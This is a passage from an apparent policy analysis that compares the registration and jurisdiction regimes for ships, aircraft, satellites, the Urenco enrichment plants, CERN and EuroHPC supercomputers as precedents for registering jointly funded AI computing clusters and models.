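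Guinea also objected that some of the people for whom Saint Vincent claimed damages were not Vincentian. The tribunal answered that the ship, its cargo and everyone involved in its operation, whatever their nationality, form a unit linked to the flag state. A venture with members in five countries may find this useful, because one government can bring a claim for all of them.

The *Saiga* was fairly typical of the ships in the tribunal's early cases. Treves, one of the judges, observed that all but two of those cases concerned ships that had changed flags at least once and had only modest connections with the state whose flag they flew.

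### A treaty that would have required more

By the time of the *Saiga* case, governments had already negotiated a stricter definition in the *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships*, a treaty adopted in February 1986 under UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *Registration of Ships*, a summary by the international ports association IAPH, lists the treaty's main requirements. A satisfactory part of the crew would have to be nationals or lawful residents of the flag state. The company owning the ship would have to be established there, have its principal place of business there, or at least keep a representative or manager there.

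The treaty also allowed a bareboat charterer, who hires a ship without a crew and takes over its operation, to register the ship. It encouraged joint ventures between shipowners of different countries but did not create a shared register for them.

The convention has never entered into force. At least 40 states with a combined 25% of world tonnage must join first, and most of the world's tonnage is now in open registries, which accept owners with little or no tie to the state. Unless some states with open registries join, nearly every other large flag state would have to. Even if the convention were in force, an owner could satisfy its rule on company presence by appointing a local representative, as the *Saiga*'s owner had done.

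### What inspections show about open registries

Open registries hold more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by deadweight tonnage, a measure of how much ships can carry, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, who cites UNCTAD's 2024 review. Their share is so large that it includes some of the best-run ships in the world as well as some of the worst.

Port inspections are the main public evidence of the difference. A ship in port is on the port state's territory, so under what is called port state control, local inspectors can board it, check its condition against international standards and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of European and North Atlantic port authorities, pools the results. It compares each flag's detentions with its inspections over three years, leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections, and sorts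 the rest into white, grey and black lists.

Liberia and the Marshall Islands have two of the largest open registries, and both have been on the white list for years. Comoros and Cameroon, which also accept foreign owners, have been on the black list. So foreign ownership doesn't by itself predict a bad safety record. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho reaches a similar view of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, based on the 2023 report of the Asia-Pacific inspection group.

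He also explains how such small states manage it. A responsible registry can now work from a few offices in global shipping centres, hire classification societies to inspect ships and remove substandard ones from the register. It doesn't need the consuls around the world, seaports and navy that lawyers in the 1950s and 1960s thought necessary. Private companies run the Liberian and Marshallese registries this way. A small state could presumably hire experts to run an AI register in much the same way, if the registrants let its inspectors in.

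Detention figures, however, count only ships that call at ports with working inspection systems, so a flag could have a good detention rate partly because its worst ships are never inspected. The "shadow fleet" of old tankers, which mostly carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, typically stays out of foreign ports and the waters just around them. The insurer Allianz, cited by Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, estimates that there are about 600 such tankers, or roughly 17% of the world's tanker fleet, and links them to more than 50 incidents.

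Gabon's registry shows how quickly a flag can attract these ships. In 2018 Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. By 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the world's fastest-growing register by tonnage. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, but its operations had not visibly changed when Cavalcanti de Mello Filho wrote. The Cook Islands took on about 50 ageing tankers in Russian trade in 2024, but its government expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, which would hardly cover legal fees if one of the tankers caused a spill.

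Cavalcanti de Mello Filho concludes that control of ships depends mainly on whether the flag state is willing, since the Marshall Islands shows that even a tiny state is able to do it. He argues that if a state knowingly shelters dangerous ships, other states may refuse to respect its exclusive jurisdiction over them. The ships would keep their nationality, but the flag would no longer protect them from enforcement by other states. He cites France as a precedent. In 1854 it refused to recognise Switzerland's right to a maritime flag because a landlocked country could not control or protect ships at sea. States accepted the flags of landlocked countries in 1919.

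His distinction between nationality and exclusive jurisdiction makes sense, because a state that keeps others out should do the policing itself. But it is hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* judgment, which found no legal basis for Guinea's refusal to recognise the ship's right to fly its flag. He thinks the tribunal confused two questions, and no court has yet adopted his correction. A state that relied on it would also need proof of what another government intended. He recommends formal reports and high-level talks before any enforcement, partly because some governments may not know what the contractor running their register is doing.

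In the meantime, governments have started to act on ownership where they already have authority. *A unified understanding of ship nationality in peace and war* describes how Britain, the EU, the United States and Canada banned Russian shipping from their ports or waters after the invasion of Ukraine. They considered a ship's ownership as well as its flag when deciding whether it was Russian.

For a computing cluster, port state control is probably a more useful precedent than the genuine link. The host state can always inspect a data centre on its land, whichever country's register it is on, whereas a tanker can avoid inspectors by staying at sea. Even under proposals for "digital flag states", one country's law would apply to a facility on another country's soil only with the host's consent.

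### Ships under the UN flag

Governments have also considered ships that belong to no state. ICAO's 1967 resolution set conditions for registering aircraft with an international organisation, but the equivalent for ships is a single sentence in UNCLOS. Article 93 states that the articles before it "do not prejudice the question" of ships that fly an organisation's flag while on its official service. It covers only the UN, its specialised agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it has no rules on who would survey such a ship, license its officers or try a crime on board.

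According to a United Nations photograph caption, two fishing trawlers bound from Hong Kong to Pusan, Korea, were the first vessels to fly the UN flag at sea. They were the first of ten that the UN's reconstruction agency had ordered for the Korean fishing industry. The boats flew the UN flag only until the agency handed them over to their new owners, who sailed them under the South Korean flag.

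A 1992 memorandum by lawyers at the United Nations describes the peacekeeping cases. During the clearance of the Suez Canal in 1956 and 1957, the UN assembled a salvage fleet of at least nine nationalities, most of it chartered from private firms. The ships flew the UN flag to show they were under its protection, but most kept their national flags as well. Flying both flags became the usual practice. Ships flew the UN flag alone only in exceptional cases, on short journeys, and the lawyers found no precedent for authorising a ship to do so in a state's territorial waters without that state's consent.

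The UN Emergency Force in Egypt presented a harder case when it acquired a landing craft that might have to cross the high seas. The UN decided that the craft would fly the UN flag on such a voyage, and then had to consider who would try a crime committed on board. It concluded that the crew's home states would, since everyone on the crew would belong to the force and those states had promised to prosecute their own soldiers. The arrangement suited a small military crew whose governments had all agreed to it in advance. It would have been much less suitable for the *Saiga*, which had a civilian crew and a private owner.

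### Leased aircraft and Article 83 *bis*

When an airline leased a foreign-registered aircraft, the original Chicago Convention left the duties with the state of registry. If an airline in Brazil leased a jet on the Irish register, for example, Ireland had to carry out all of those duties, even if the jet never landed in Ireland. Brazil supervised the airline but had no power under the Convention to take them over.

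In 1977 Sirag-Eldin compared several remedies, including changes to ICAO's technical standards, a separate treaty and agreements between pairs of states. ICAO's Assembly chose to amend the Convention, adopting Article 83 *bis* in October 1980. The article did not take effect until June 1997, when enough states had ratified it.

The article applies when an operator uses an aircraft under a lease, charter, interchange or similar arrangement and has its principal place of business (or, if it has none, its permanent residence) in a state other than the state of registry. A lease does not transfer any duties by itself. The two governments must agree to the transfer, which can cover all or only some of the duties on a fixed list. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties transferred.

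| Function under the Chicago Convention | Can the state of registry transfer it? |
|---|---|
| Enforcing the rules of the air (Article 12) | Yes |
| Licensing the radio (Article 30) | Yes |
| Certifying airworthiness (Article 31) | Yes |
| Licensing the crew (Article 32(a)) | Yes |
| Giving nationality and keeping the register entry (Articles 17 to 19) | No |
| Reporting who owns the aircraft (Article 21) | No |
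| Sending observers to a foreign accident inquiry (Article 26) | No |

Other governments also need to know whom to hold responsible. A transfer therefore has no effect on them until the two states register their agreement with the ICAO Council and it becomes public, or until one of the two tells them directly. States that have not ratified Article 83 *bis* don't have to recognise the transfer, so an inspector in one of them could still hold Ireland responsible for the Brazilian airline's certificates.

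The final paragraph of Article 83 *bis* extends the procedure to the joint airlines that Article 77 covers. Under joint registration every member answers for every duty, whereas Article 83 *bis* releases one state from a duty when another takes it on. Governments reluctant to answer for a whole consortium's fleet may find such a transfer easier to accept.

In the example of the jointly funded model, A could keep the entry for the cluster on its soil and transfer the job of checking training runs to C, where the operator is based. B, D and everyone else would learn from a public notice that they should take complaints about training to C. This would work only if C had competent inspectors and was willing to use them, because A would no longer be responsible if C did the job badly.

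### A registry for creditors

Article 83 *bis* settles who supervises a leased aircraft, but it doesn't protect the owner if the airline stops paying. The aircraft may then be in a country whose courts are slow or whose law doesn't recognise the owner's claim. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol have addressed this problem since 2006 through the International Registry in Dublin. Lenders and lessors can record their claims there, as can sellers who keep ownership until the buyer has paid in full. A registered claim generally takes priority over an unregistered one, even if the creditor who registered knew about the other.

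An entry there doesn't give an aircraft a nationality or require any government to inspect it or license its pilots. A jet could therefore be on the Irish register, under Brazilian safety supervision, with a French bank's claim recorded in Dublin. The protocol uses a separate term, "aircraft register", for the list that records nationality. Either a state or a common mark registering authority may keep this list, so the protocol also covers aircraft on joint registers, though these are rare.

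The two kinds of register are linked when a creditor wants its aircraft back. In states that have accepted this part of the protocol, an airline can sign an authorisation for its creditor. If the airline defaults, the creditor can present it to the aviation authority, which must then remove the aircraft from the national register and help export it, subject to safety laws.

The war in Ukraine strained this system. Russian airlines were leasing hundreds of aircraft on Bermuda's register, and Bermuda still issued their airworthiness certificates. In March 2022 it suspended those certificates because sanctions prevented it from confirming that the aircraft were safe. Russia then let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register before they had been removed from the old one, although Article 18 of the Chicago Convention forbids registration in two states. ICAO objected. The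 lessors' claims remained on the list in Dublin, but most of the aircraft stayed in Russia.

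## Satellites and space stations, 1967 to 2023: choosing one state among several

The space treaties provide for launches that involve several states. A satellite can belong to a company in one country and be launched on a second country's rocket from a third country's territory. Under the treaties, all three states are liable if the satellite causes damage, and they must choose one of themselves to register it.

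### One state registers, but all of them stay liable

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, deals with responsibility, liability and registration in separate articles. Article VI makes a state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and anyone on board.

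Schmidt-Tedd and Gerhard (2005) explain in *How to Adapt the Present Regime for Registration of Space Objects* that registering a space object gives a state jurisdiction over it because no state is sovereign in space. Listing a computing cluster on an AI register wouldn't have the same effect, because the cluster is on the ground, where the host state's law already applies.

The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (the Registration Convention), in force since 1976, sets the procedure for registration. It calls any state with one of the links in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty a "launching state". When an object has two or more launching states, Article II(2) of the Convention requires them to "jointly determine which one of them shall register the object". They may make separate agreements about jurisdiction and control. The chosen state enters the object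 on its national register and sends details to the UN, where the Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) keeps an international list.

The Convention has no rule for launching states that fail to agree. Schmidt-Tedd and Gerhard, who worked at Germany's space agency, found that states often ignored Article II(2) for commercial satellites. They wanted each registrar to ask first whether its own state had a duty to register, and only then whether another state did. Governments would then have overlapping claims to settle, instead of satellites that each leaves for another to register.

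The compulsory entry gives only the launching states, a name or number for the object, the date and place of launch, four measurements of the orbit and the object's general function. It doesn't have to name the company that owns or operates the satellite. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study of national practice, found that nearly two-thirds of the participants that registered satellites had volunteered that name in their latest filings. Some states described military satellites in terms as vague as "Earth observation". One participant said that its registration authority had no power to inspect or verify what operators reported. An AI register with entries like these would show which government to contact about a cluster, but very little about what the cluster was doing.

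States outside the Convention can register voluntarily under a General Assembly resolution of 1961, and 22 had done so by October 2023. According to the study, states had registered 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites, or more than nine in ten. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* put the share at about 85% in early 2026. The two figures may not count exactly the same objects. Late paperwork also lowers the share when launches are growing quickly, and UNOOSA was still processing 24 submissions in February 2026. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that governments had become less willing to register.

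### Organisations that register their own satellites

Article VII of the Registration Convention lets an intergovernmental organisation register satellites itself. The organisation must conduct space activities and declare that it accepts the Convention's rights and obligations. A majority of its member states must also be parties to both the Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. These conditions are looser than ICAO's 1967 terms for aircraft, under which every member state had to be a party to the Chicago Convention.

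By October 2023, four organisations had made the declaration: the European Space Agency (ESA), the weather-satellite organisation Eumetsat, Eutelsat and Intersputnik. Only ESA and Eumetsat had registered anything. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) lists Eumetsat among the states, with its own submission. A French company took over Eutelsat's satellites in 2001, which may explain why Eutelsat had registered nothing.

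Member states can't escape their obligations by registering through an organisation. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the organisation and its participating member states are both responsible for complying with the treaty. Article XIII allows another government to take practical questions to the organisation or to one of its members.

ESA and Eumetsat provide a working example of registration by an international body, which aviation has lacked. However, they register satellites from their own programmes, so each is both registrar and registrant. They already have the engineers and the data, and don't have to get information from a reluctant company. If states A, B and C created an organisation to build and run their AI model, it could register the model in much the same way. An international body that registered other people's clusters would need inspection powers that ESA has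 never needed as a registrar.

An organisation also lacks many of the powers that make up a state's jurisdiction. ESA can make rules for its staff and contractors, but it has no criminal courts or patent law. The governments behind the International Space Station had to work around this.

### The space station, one module at a time

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the station's intergovernmental agreement in January 1998. The European states act as one partner. Under Article 5, each partner registers the parts of the station it supplies, and the Europeans delegate this to ESA, so Japan registers its Kibo laboratory and ESA registers the Columbus laboratory.

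Under the International Space Station agreement, each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the parts it registers and over crew members who are its nationals. A Japanese astronaut therefore remains under Japanese jurisdiction while working in an American module. This departs from the general rule in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, which gives the registering state control over everyone on board. Article II(2) of the Registration Convention permits such agreements.

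If the Japanese astronaut damaged the American module, Japan could prosecute. The United States could ask for consultations, and could prosecute if, within 90 days, Japan either agreed or failed to promise to refer the case to Japanese prosecutors. For patents, the agreement treats an invention made in Kibo as made in Japan. Because ESA has no patent law, any of the European partner states may treat an invention made in Columbus as made on its own territory. The partners also waive most damage claims against one another, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct.

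Before they launched the first module, the station partners agreed which country would be responsible when parts registered in different countries were joined. Most spacecraft that meet in orbit have no such agreement. Payload's *International Partnerships Complicate Space Registry, State Says* quotes Ryan Guglietta, a US State Department official, as saying that one mission might involve "10 multinational touches". He asked which country would be responsible if a spacecraft registered in one country attached itself to an object registered in another.

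A joint computing cluster could partly follow the same approach. State A could register the building and its power supply, State B the chips its company owns, and State C the control software. If the cooling system failed, everyone would know which government to contact. But a training run uses all of these parts at once, so the three entries wouldn't show who was accountable for the resulting AI model. The partners would need a further rule for the model, just as the space station partners needed one for inventions.

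### One government files for the group

Satellites also need radio frequencies, which governments apply for by filing with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. A company has to file through a national administration. The ITU's Radio Regulations allow one administration to act for a named group of administrations. France files for Galileo, the EU's navigation system, and Saudi Arabia files for Arabsat, a satellite organisation set up by Arab states.

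The filing administration sends the planned frequencies and orbits to the ITU, which publishes them. Other administrations can then object that the new system would interfere with theirs, and the governments concerned try to coordinate. If the filing satisfies the rules, the ITU records the frequencies in its master register, which gives them international recognition and protection from interference. The other members of the group keep the right to respond for their own networks. Germany could therefore defend a German satellite against interference from Galileo even though France had filed for the group.

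France has fewer obligations under this arrangement than it would as the state of registry, because filing frequencies does not make it a launching state. Filing also benefits the operator, since some governments require proof of a frequency allocation before they license a satellite. Officials in the 2023 study said that satellite companies mostly understood the ITU's requirements but knew much less about registration, and sometimes didn't treat it as a priority. One official claimed that companies register for prestige and publicity, but that evidently doesn't motivate all of them. An AI register would probably receive more complete filings if operators needed an entry to buy chips or enter a market.

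### What governments told the UN in 2023

For its 2023 study, UNOOSA asked governments how they choose the registering state. It sent questionnaires to all the permanent missions to the UN in Vienna and interviewed national officials. Forty-six states and ESA responded, and more than 75 people took part in the interviews. UNOOSA also drew on its own registers and a May 2023 meeting of registration officials. The United States, India, Japan and France took part, but China and Russia did not. Five of the participating states had never launched anything into orbit.

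Many respondents mentioned four considerations:

- whether the state had licensed the activity, the rocket or the launch
- whether a national company or institution owned or financed the satellite
- whether a national company or institution had effective control of it
- whether the state could continually supervise the operator

Ownership and effective control were among the most common factors, but officials combined them in different ways. One said that ownership was irrelevant under national law, because a satellite can change owners while the same company keeps operating it. Others would not usually register a satellite owned by one of their nationals if it was operated from abroad. For the jointly funded AI model, ownership of the cluster would favour B, while control and supervision of the operator would favour C. A licence might favour either A or C, depending on whether it covered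 the data centre or the training.

One state had changed its law on this point. Under its old test, the responsible state was the one with "the hand on the joystick", meaning the state that manoeuvred the satellite. Under the new test, it is the state with legal authority over whoever manoeuvres the satellite. These can be different states if a company from one country steers its satellite from a control room in another. The newer test seems better suited to computing clusters, because engineers can run a cluster remotely and move to another office without changing employers.

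A registrar who uses this test still has to decide which state has authority over the company. Schmidt-Tedd and Gerhard compare three ways to determine a company's nationality: where it is incorporated, where it has its seat and who controls its shares. They prefer the registered seat because a registrar can establish it without investigating the shareholders. However, a company can choose its registered seat for convenience, as shipowners choose flags. A consortium with no legal personality, such as SAS, might not have a single seat.

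Some officials in the study also favoured one licence for a whole constellation of satellites, even a large one, but they noted that the Convention requires each satellite to be registered separately. One state had put two satellites on the same licence, and its numbering system gave both the same national designation. AI registrars could have a similar problem if they grouped related models into families, as McKernon and colleagues propose, without giving each version its own identifier.

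These answers show what officials considered important, but not how often each factor decided a real case. The study reports most results as "some", "many" or "a few" participants, and each state counts once whether it has thousands of satellites or none. Because the quotations are anonymous, readers can't compare an official's account with that country's law or filings. UNOOSA did review the participants' registration records with them, which is some check on whether they had registered their satellites, but not on why they chose one state over another.

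Anonymity may also have made officials more candid. Fewer than a third of the participants bound by the Convention said they notify, or would notify, the UN when a satellite leaves orbit, although the Convention requires it. Some had not yet had a satellite come down, so this figure doesn't measure how many broke the rule.

### Two satellites that nobody registered

The factors in the study help only if some state is willing to register. In 2002, the French company Arianespace launched the communications satellites NSS-6 and NSS-7 from French territory. The American company Lockheed Martin had built them for the Dutch company New Skies, which took ownership once they were in orbit. EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space* reports that both were still missing from the UN register more than 15 years later.

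France was clearly a launching state because it had provided the territory. The United States arguably procured the launches through Lockheed Martin, which signed the contracts with Arianespace. The Netherlands denied being a launching state, pointing out that New Skies had received the satellites only after people outside Dutch jurisdiction had launched and positioned them. But it accepted responsibility for them under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

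*Lost in Space* rejects the Dutch position because New Skies had ordered the satellites, and "procure" is broad enough to cover that. In 2005, Schmidt-Tedd and Gerhard had proposed a similar test based on in whose interest the launch took place, or whether it would have happened without the customer's order. By that test the Netherlands was a launching state, and it was also the state best placed to supervise New Skies. But the Convention doesn't define "procure", and Spanish-speaking officials in the UN study noted that their version uses a verb meaning "promote". The Dutch reading was convenient for the Netherlands, but the text doesn't plainly exclude it.

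EJIL Blog proposes that the state providing the launch site should have to register the satellite by default, unless another launching state agrees to. If one country runs a launch facility on another's soil, as Russia does at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, the country running it would have the duty. Under this rule, France would probably have made Arianespace demand a registration promise from Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin would have demanded one from New Skies, which would have had to obtain it from the Dutch government before signing.

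This rule makes France the registrar even though it had no continuing interest in the satellites. Its purpose is to give the state that can stop a launch a reason to insist on a better registrar. Something similar already happens without the rule. Several participants in the UN study said that they don't authorise a launch until the states involved have agreed who will register. Some have standing agreements with other governments, and some launch companies also ask who will register. In extreme cases, states with launch sites have reluctantly registered foreign satellites so that they wouldn't be left unregistered, as "orphans".

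The host state of an AI cluster has similar leverage before it approves the building or connects it to the grid. A default rule could require the host to register the cluster unless one of the other states agreed to do so. The host would then have a reason to settle the question while the others still needed its permission.

A binding rule for satellites would be harder to obtain. Amendments to the Registration Convention apply only to the states that accept them, and states with launch sites have little reason to accept such a rule. *Lost in Space* therefore suggests a non-binding General Assembly recommendation.

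### A satellite sold in orbit

The Netherlands could at least have claimed that New Skies had procured its satellites. A country can't make that argument when its company buys a satellite years after the launch. Suppose a Japanese company launches a satellite from Japan on a Japanese rocket, and Japan registers it. Five years later, the company sells it to a firm in Peru that had no part in the launch.

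Japan remains liable for damage, because a launching state never loses that status. It also keeps jurisdiction and control under Article VIII as long as the satellite is on its register, even though a Peruvian firm now sends the commands. Peru has authority over that firm and must supervise it under Article VI, but it can't become the state of registry, because the Convention reserves that role for launching states. *On-Orbit Transfer of Satellites between States* (Dasgupta, 2016) concludes that space law allows such sales but that its drafters could not have foreseen them.

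Japan could keep the entry and tell the UN about the change. UNOOSA's model form has a section for this, with spaces for the date and the new owner or operator. The two governments could also agree that Peru will supervise the satellite and reimburse Japan for any claims, but a third country could still claim against Japan. Article 83 *bis* lets an aircraft's state of registry hand over certain duties and be released from them, but the Registration Convention has no equivalent.

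Some governments in the UN study would instead remove the satellite from their register. One requires the seller to provide a letter from the future foreign operator promising that its own state will register the satellite and that the UN will be notified. This keeps the satellite registered, but if the buyer's state was never a launching state, its entry doesn't fit the Convention's definition. Other governments said their law would prevent them from accepting the satellite. One said a sale had surprised it because the companies had not told it beforehand.

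A sale can also leave a satellite on two registers. A British broadcasting satellite sold to Sweden in the 1990s appeared on the British register as BSB-1A and on the Swedish one as Sirius-1. Governments have still not settled how to handle such transfers. UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists a June event on satellite transfers between states, subtitled "What Works, What Doesn't, What's Next".

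Some states deal with part of the problem through supplementary registers, separate national lists of satellites in which a state has an interest but for which it is not the state of registry. Peru could put the satellite on such a list while Japan kept the main entry. States with launch sites use or are considering these registers to track foreign satellites launched from their territory. Most participants in the UN study had never heard of the idea. An entry on a supplementary register also doesn't give a state the jurisdiction that Article VIII gives the state of registry.

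For the joint AI model, C could keep the main entry while A listed the cluster, B its company's chips and D the service sold to its residents. Each government would have a record of what it could regulate under its own law, whether or not it kept the main entry. The lists would need a shared identifier, or officials might not realise that the entries were parts of the same project.

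## Jointly owned plants and computers on one state's soil, 1970 to 2026

A large training cluster stays where its owners built it, so it is more like a factory than a ship or a satellite. European governments have shared uranium plants, laboratories and supercomputers for decades. Since the host state's law already applies at these sites, the partners have mainly had to settle who reports on them, who may inspect them, and how much say the other members get.

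### Who declares Urenco's plants to inspectors

Urenco enriches uranium, which means it raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both the low-enriched uranium that power stations need and the very highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Governments therefore want to know how much uranium goes into a plant, how much comes out and how enriched it is.

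Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the centrifuge together in the Treaty of Almelo of March 1970, and Urenco followed in 1971. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) lists Urenco's shareholders as the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON. The company's European plants are at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany.

The treaty, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), creates a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee decides unanimously on exports of the technology, secrecy, the sites of major plants and questions about safeguards (the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons). It can also give the joint companies binding orders. But it has no role in daily operations,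 according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, and it doesn't do the accounting for uranium.

Article VII leaves that accounting to the systems "applicable in the respective territories" of the three partners. In 1970 this meant Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, for Germany and the Netherlands, and the British government's system for Britain. The partners had to consult and visit one another to make sure these systems were good enough.

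At Gronau and Almelo, the operator still sends its plant description and uranium accounts to the European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards. The Commission checks them with its own inspectors and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also sends inspectors. The IAEA's role is based on a treaty that the Centre for International Law publishes as *1973 Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands*. Euratom is also a party.

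So the operator is the registrant, Euratom is the registrar, and the IAEA verifies what Euratom reports to it. The British and Dutch stakes in Gronau do not change these roles. Nobody divides Gronau's uranium among its shareholders' countries the way the Scandinavian airlines divided their fleet among three registers by ownership.

Nuclear material was accounted for by territory, but the partners share responsibility for the technology. Under Article VI, they undertake "jointly and separately" that nothing from the collaboration will help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. In 2013, when the shareholders were considering a sale, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the governments, not the shareholders, were ultimately responsible for the security of Urenco's know-how.

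This division would suit an AI consortium quite well. A cluster, like a stock of uranium, is in one place, and an inspector can check it against a list. Model weights are more like centrifuge designs, because a copy can leave the country without anything going missing from the plant. State A could account for the cluster while A, B and C all answered for the weights. Shared responsibility does not guarantee security, though. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge consortium, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

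The treaty also sets out how to resolve disputes between the partners, which ICAO's resolution on joint aircraft registers left to the members. A dispute goes first to the Joint Committee, then to the governments and finally to arbitrators, who decide by majority with no appeal. However, any partner can block arbitration on security grounds, and governments that shared a powerful AI model would probably be tempted to do that often.

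The other problem is that a partner may leave. After the treaty's first ten years, any government could withdraw with a year's notice, but the articles on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards would stay in force until the partners replaced them. A consortium that shared model weights would need a similar clause, since a departing member could keep a copy.

### Capenhurst after Euratom

Britain joined Euratom in 1973, so Capenhurst moved from the British system to the European one. It moved back when Britain left. Urenco owned the plant throughout, and the British government kept its third of the company.

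The second move took a lot of preparation. According to a UK government review, the new safeguards regulations came into force at the end of the Brexit transition period and were meant to match Euratom's effectiveness and coverage. Britain had signed two replacement agreements with the IAEA more than two years earlier, on 7 June 2018. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had to build a new team with new systems and processes, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

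British operators now report to ONR, and ONR reports to the IAEA. In 2025 there were more than a thousand reports, with about 500,000 lines of data from 67 accounting areas, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections and asked for improvements after two. ONR's *Capenhurst Works (UUK)* (2024) records a visit to Urenco the previous summer. Britain reports separately to the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom under nuclear trade agreements. A state that takes over a register may therefore have to replace arrangements with countries that never owned any part of the plant.

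British rules and the IAEA agreement still require different formats, so the records at British sites differ from the reports that ONR sends abroad. ONR was still helping the IAEA to understand the differences in 2025. Britain is also replacing the form on which operators describe their plants, inherited from Euratom, with the IAEA's own. ONR guidance allows until July 2029 for the change, more than eight years after the day legal responsibility changed.

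The IAEA also has different rights at Urenco's three plants. Germany and the Netherlands have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state and accepts safeguards under a "voluntary offer", in which it makes civil facilities available and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. In 2025 the agency chose four facilities on two sites and inspected them 31 times. Britain can also withdraw material from safeguards.

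An international inspector's access therefore depends on the host state, even when the owners and the technology are the same. If the joint AI project had one cluster in A and another in C, a common register could list both, but the registrar might have the right to enter only one.

### A request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restart production of fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether Britain's partners in Urenco could refuse.

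The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapon-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine reactors. A panel of arms-control experts thinks the treaty would keep Capenhurst on the list of places open to IAEA inspection, though Britain could legally withdraw the military material. The panel expects Britain to build a separate plant instead. The treaty reserves only the commercial use of centrifuges to Urenco, so a military plant could operate outside Urenco and the treaty's safeguards clause.

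Neither Germany nor the Netherlands has a treaty power to stop such a plant. They could try to deny it centrifuges by instructing their representatives to vote against supply from the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French firm Orano own equally. The panel points out that this would technically be an internal company matter, and that it's unclear how much the public would learn about it.

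The Dutch seem unlikely to object. Their foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco began, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence, and that Urenco had to cooperate. The panel couldn't say whether anyone had documented that reservation at the time. Germany had made no public statement by July, when the panel wrote.

The partners' shares in the supplier may therefore give them more control over this decision than the treaty does. State A might likewise want to use what it learned from the joint cluster to build its own military cluster. B and C could object only if their agreement covered that case, or if A still needed something from their companies, such as chips.

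### One laboratory and two host states

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has tunnels on both sides of the French-Swiss border. Particles in its largest ring cross the border thousands of times a second, and the work produces radiation that both countries regulate.

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with more than twenty member states. Forkel-Wirth (2016), in slides on CERN's radiation safety, explains that its legal immunities exist to protect it from direct influence by any single member. Its two host states could not apply their ordinary inspection laws to it as they would to a local company.

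Before 2010, France and Switzerland each had their own agreements with CERN. According to a CERN paper, this led to different rules and methods of cooperation on the French and Swiss parts of a site that was technically a single entity. CERN had seen the need for one framework for several years, and its bulletin reported in 2010 that negotiations with the French nuclear safety authority (ASN) and the Swiss public health office had started about 18 months earlier.

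The *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), which CERN also signed, took effect in September 2011. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) describes it as a formal framework for the host states to monitor safety while respecting CERN's status as an international organisation. Broadly, CERN writes the safety rules for its site and is responsible for applying them, and the French and Swiss authorities jointly review its work.

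Oversight here was based on territory, since the two hosts are the only states in the agreement. The other members vote on CERN's programme and budget in its governing council, but they don't send their own radiation inspectors. This division is reasonable because people living near the site would suffer most from an accident. It fits AI less well because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, including in B, C and D. Inspectors from A might be the right people to check a cluster's cooling and power supply, but they may not have the best claim to judge the model.

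CERN's experience is more relevant to a cluster split between two countries. If data centres on both sides of a border train one model, two unconnected registrars would each see half of the run. A single entry with joint inspections would work better, although France and Switzerland had the advantage of experienced regulators and an organisation that wanted the agreement.

### Supercomputers with many members

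The EU already owns large computers on member states' soil through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools money from the EU, participating countries and private partners. EuroHPC owns its most powerful machines outright and shares ownership of some smaller ones with national institutions. Each machine stands in one participating country, where a "hosting entity" operates it under an agreement with EuroHPC.

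LUMI, one of the largest, is in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC owns it, and CSC, a Finnish non-profit company, hosts and operates it. Eleven countries belong to the LUMI consortium: Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. Half the computing time goes to EuroHPC, which awards it to users across Europe. The consortium countries divide the other half in proportion to what each paid, and each allocates its own share.

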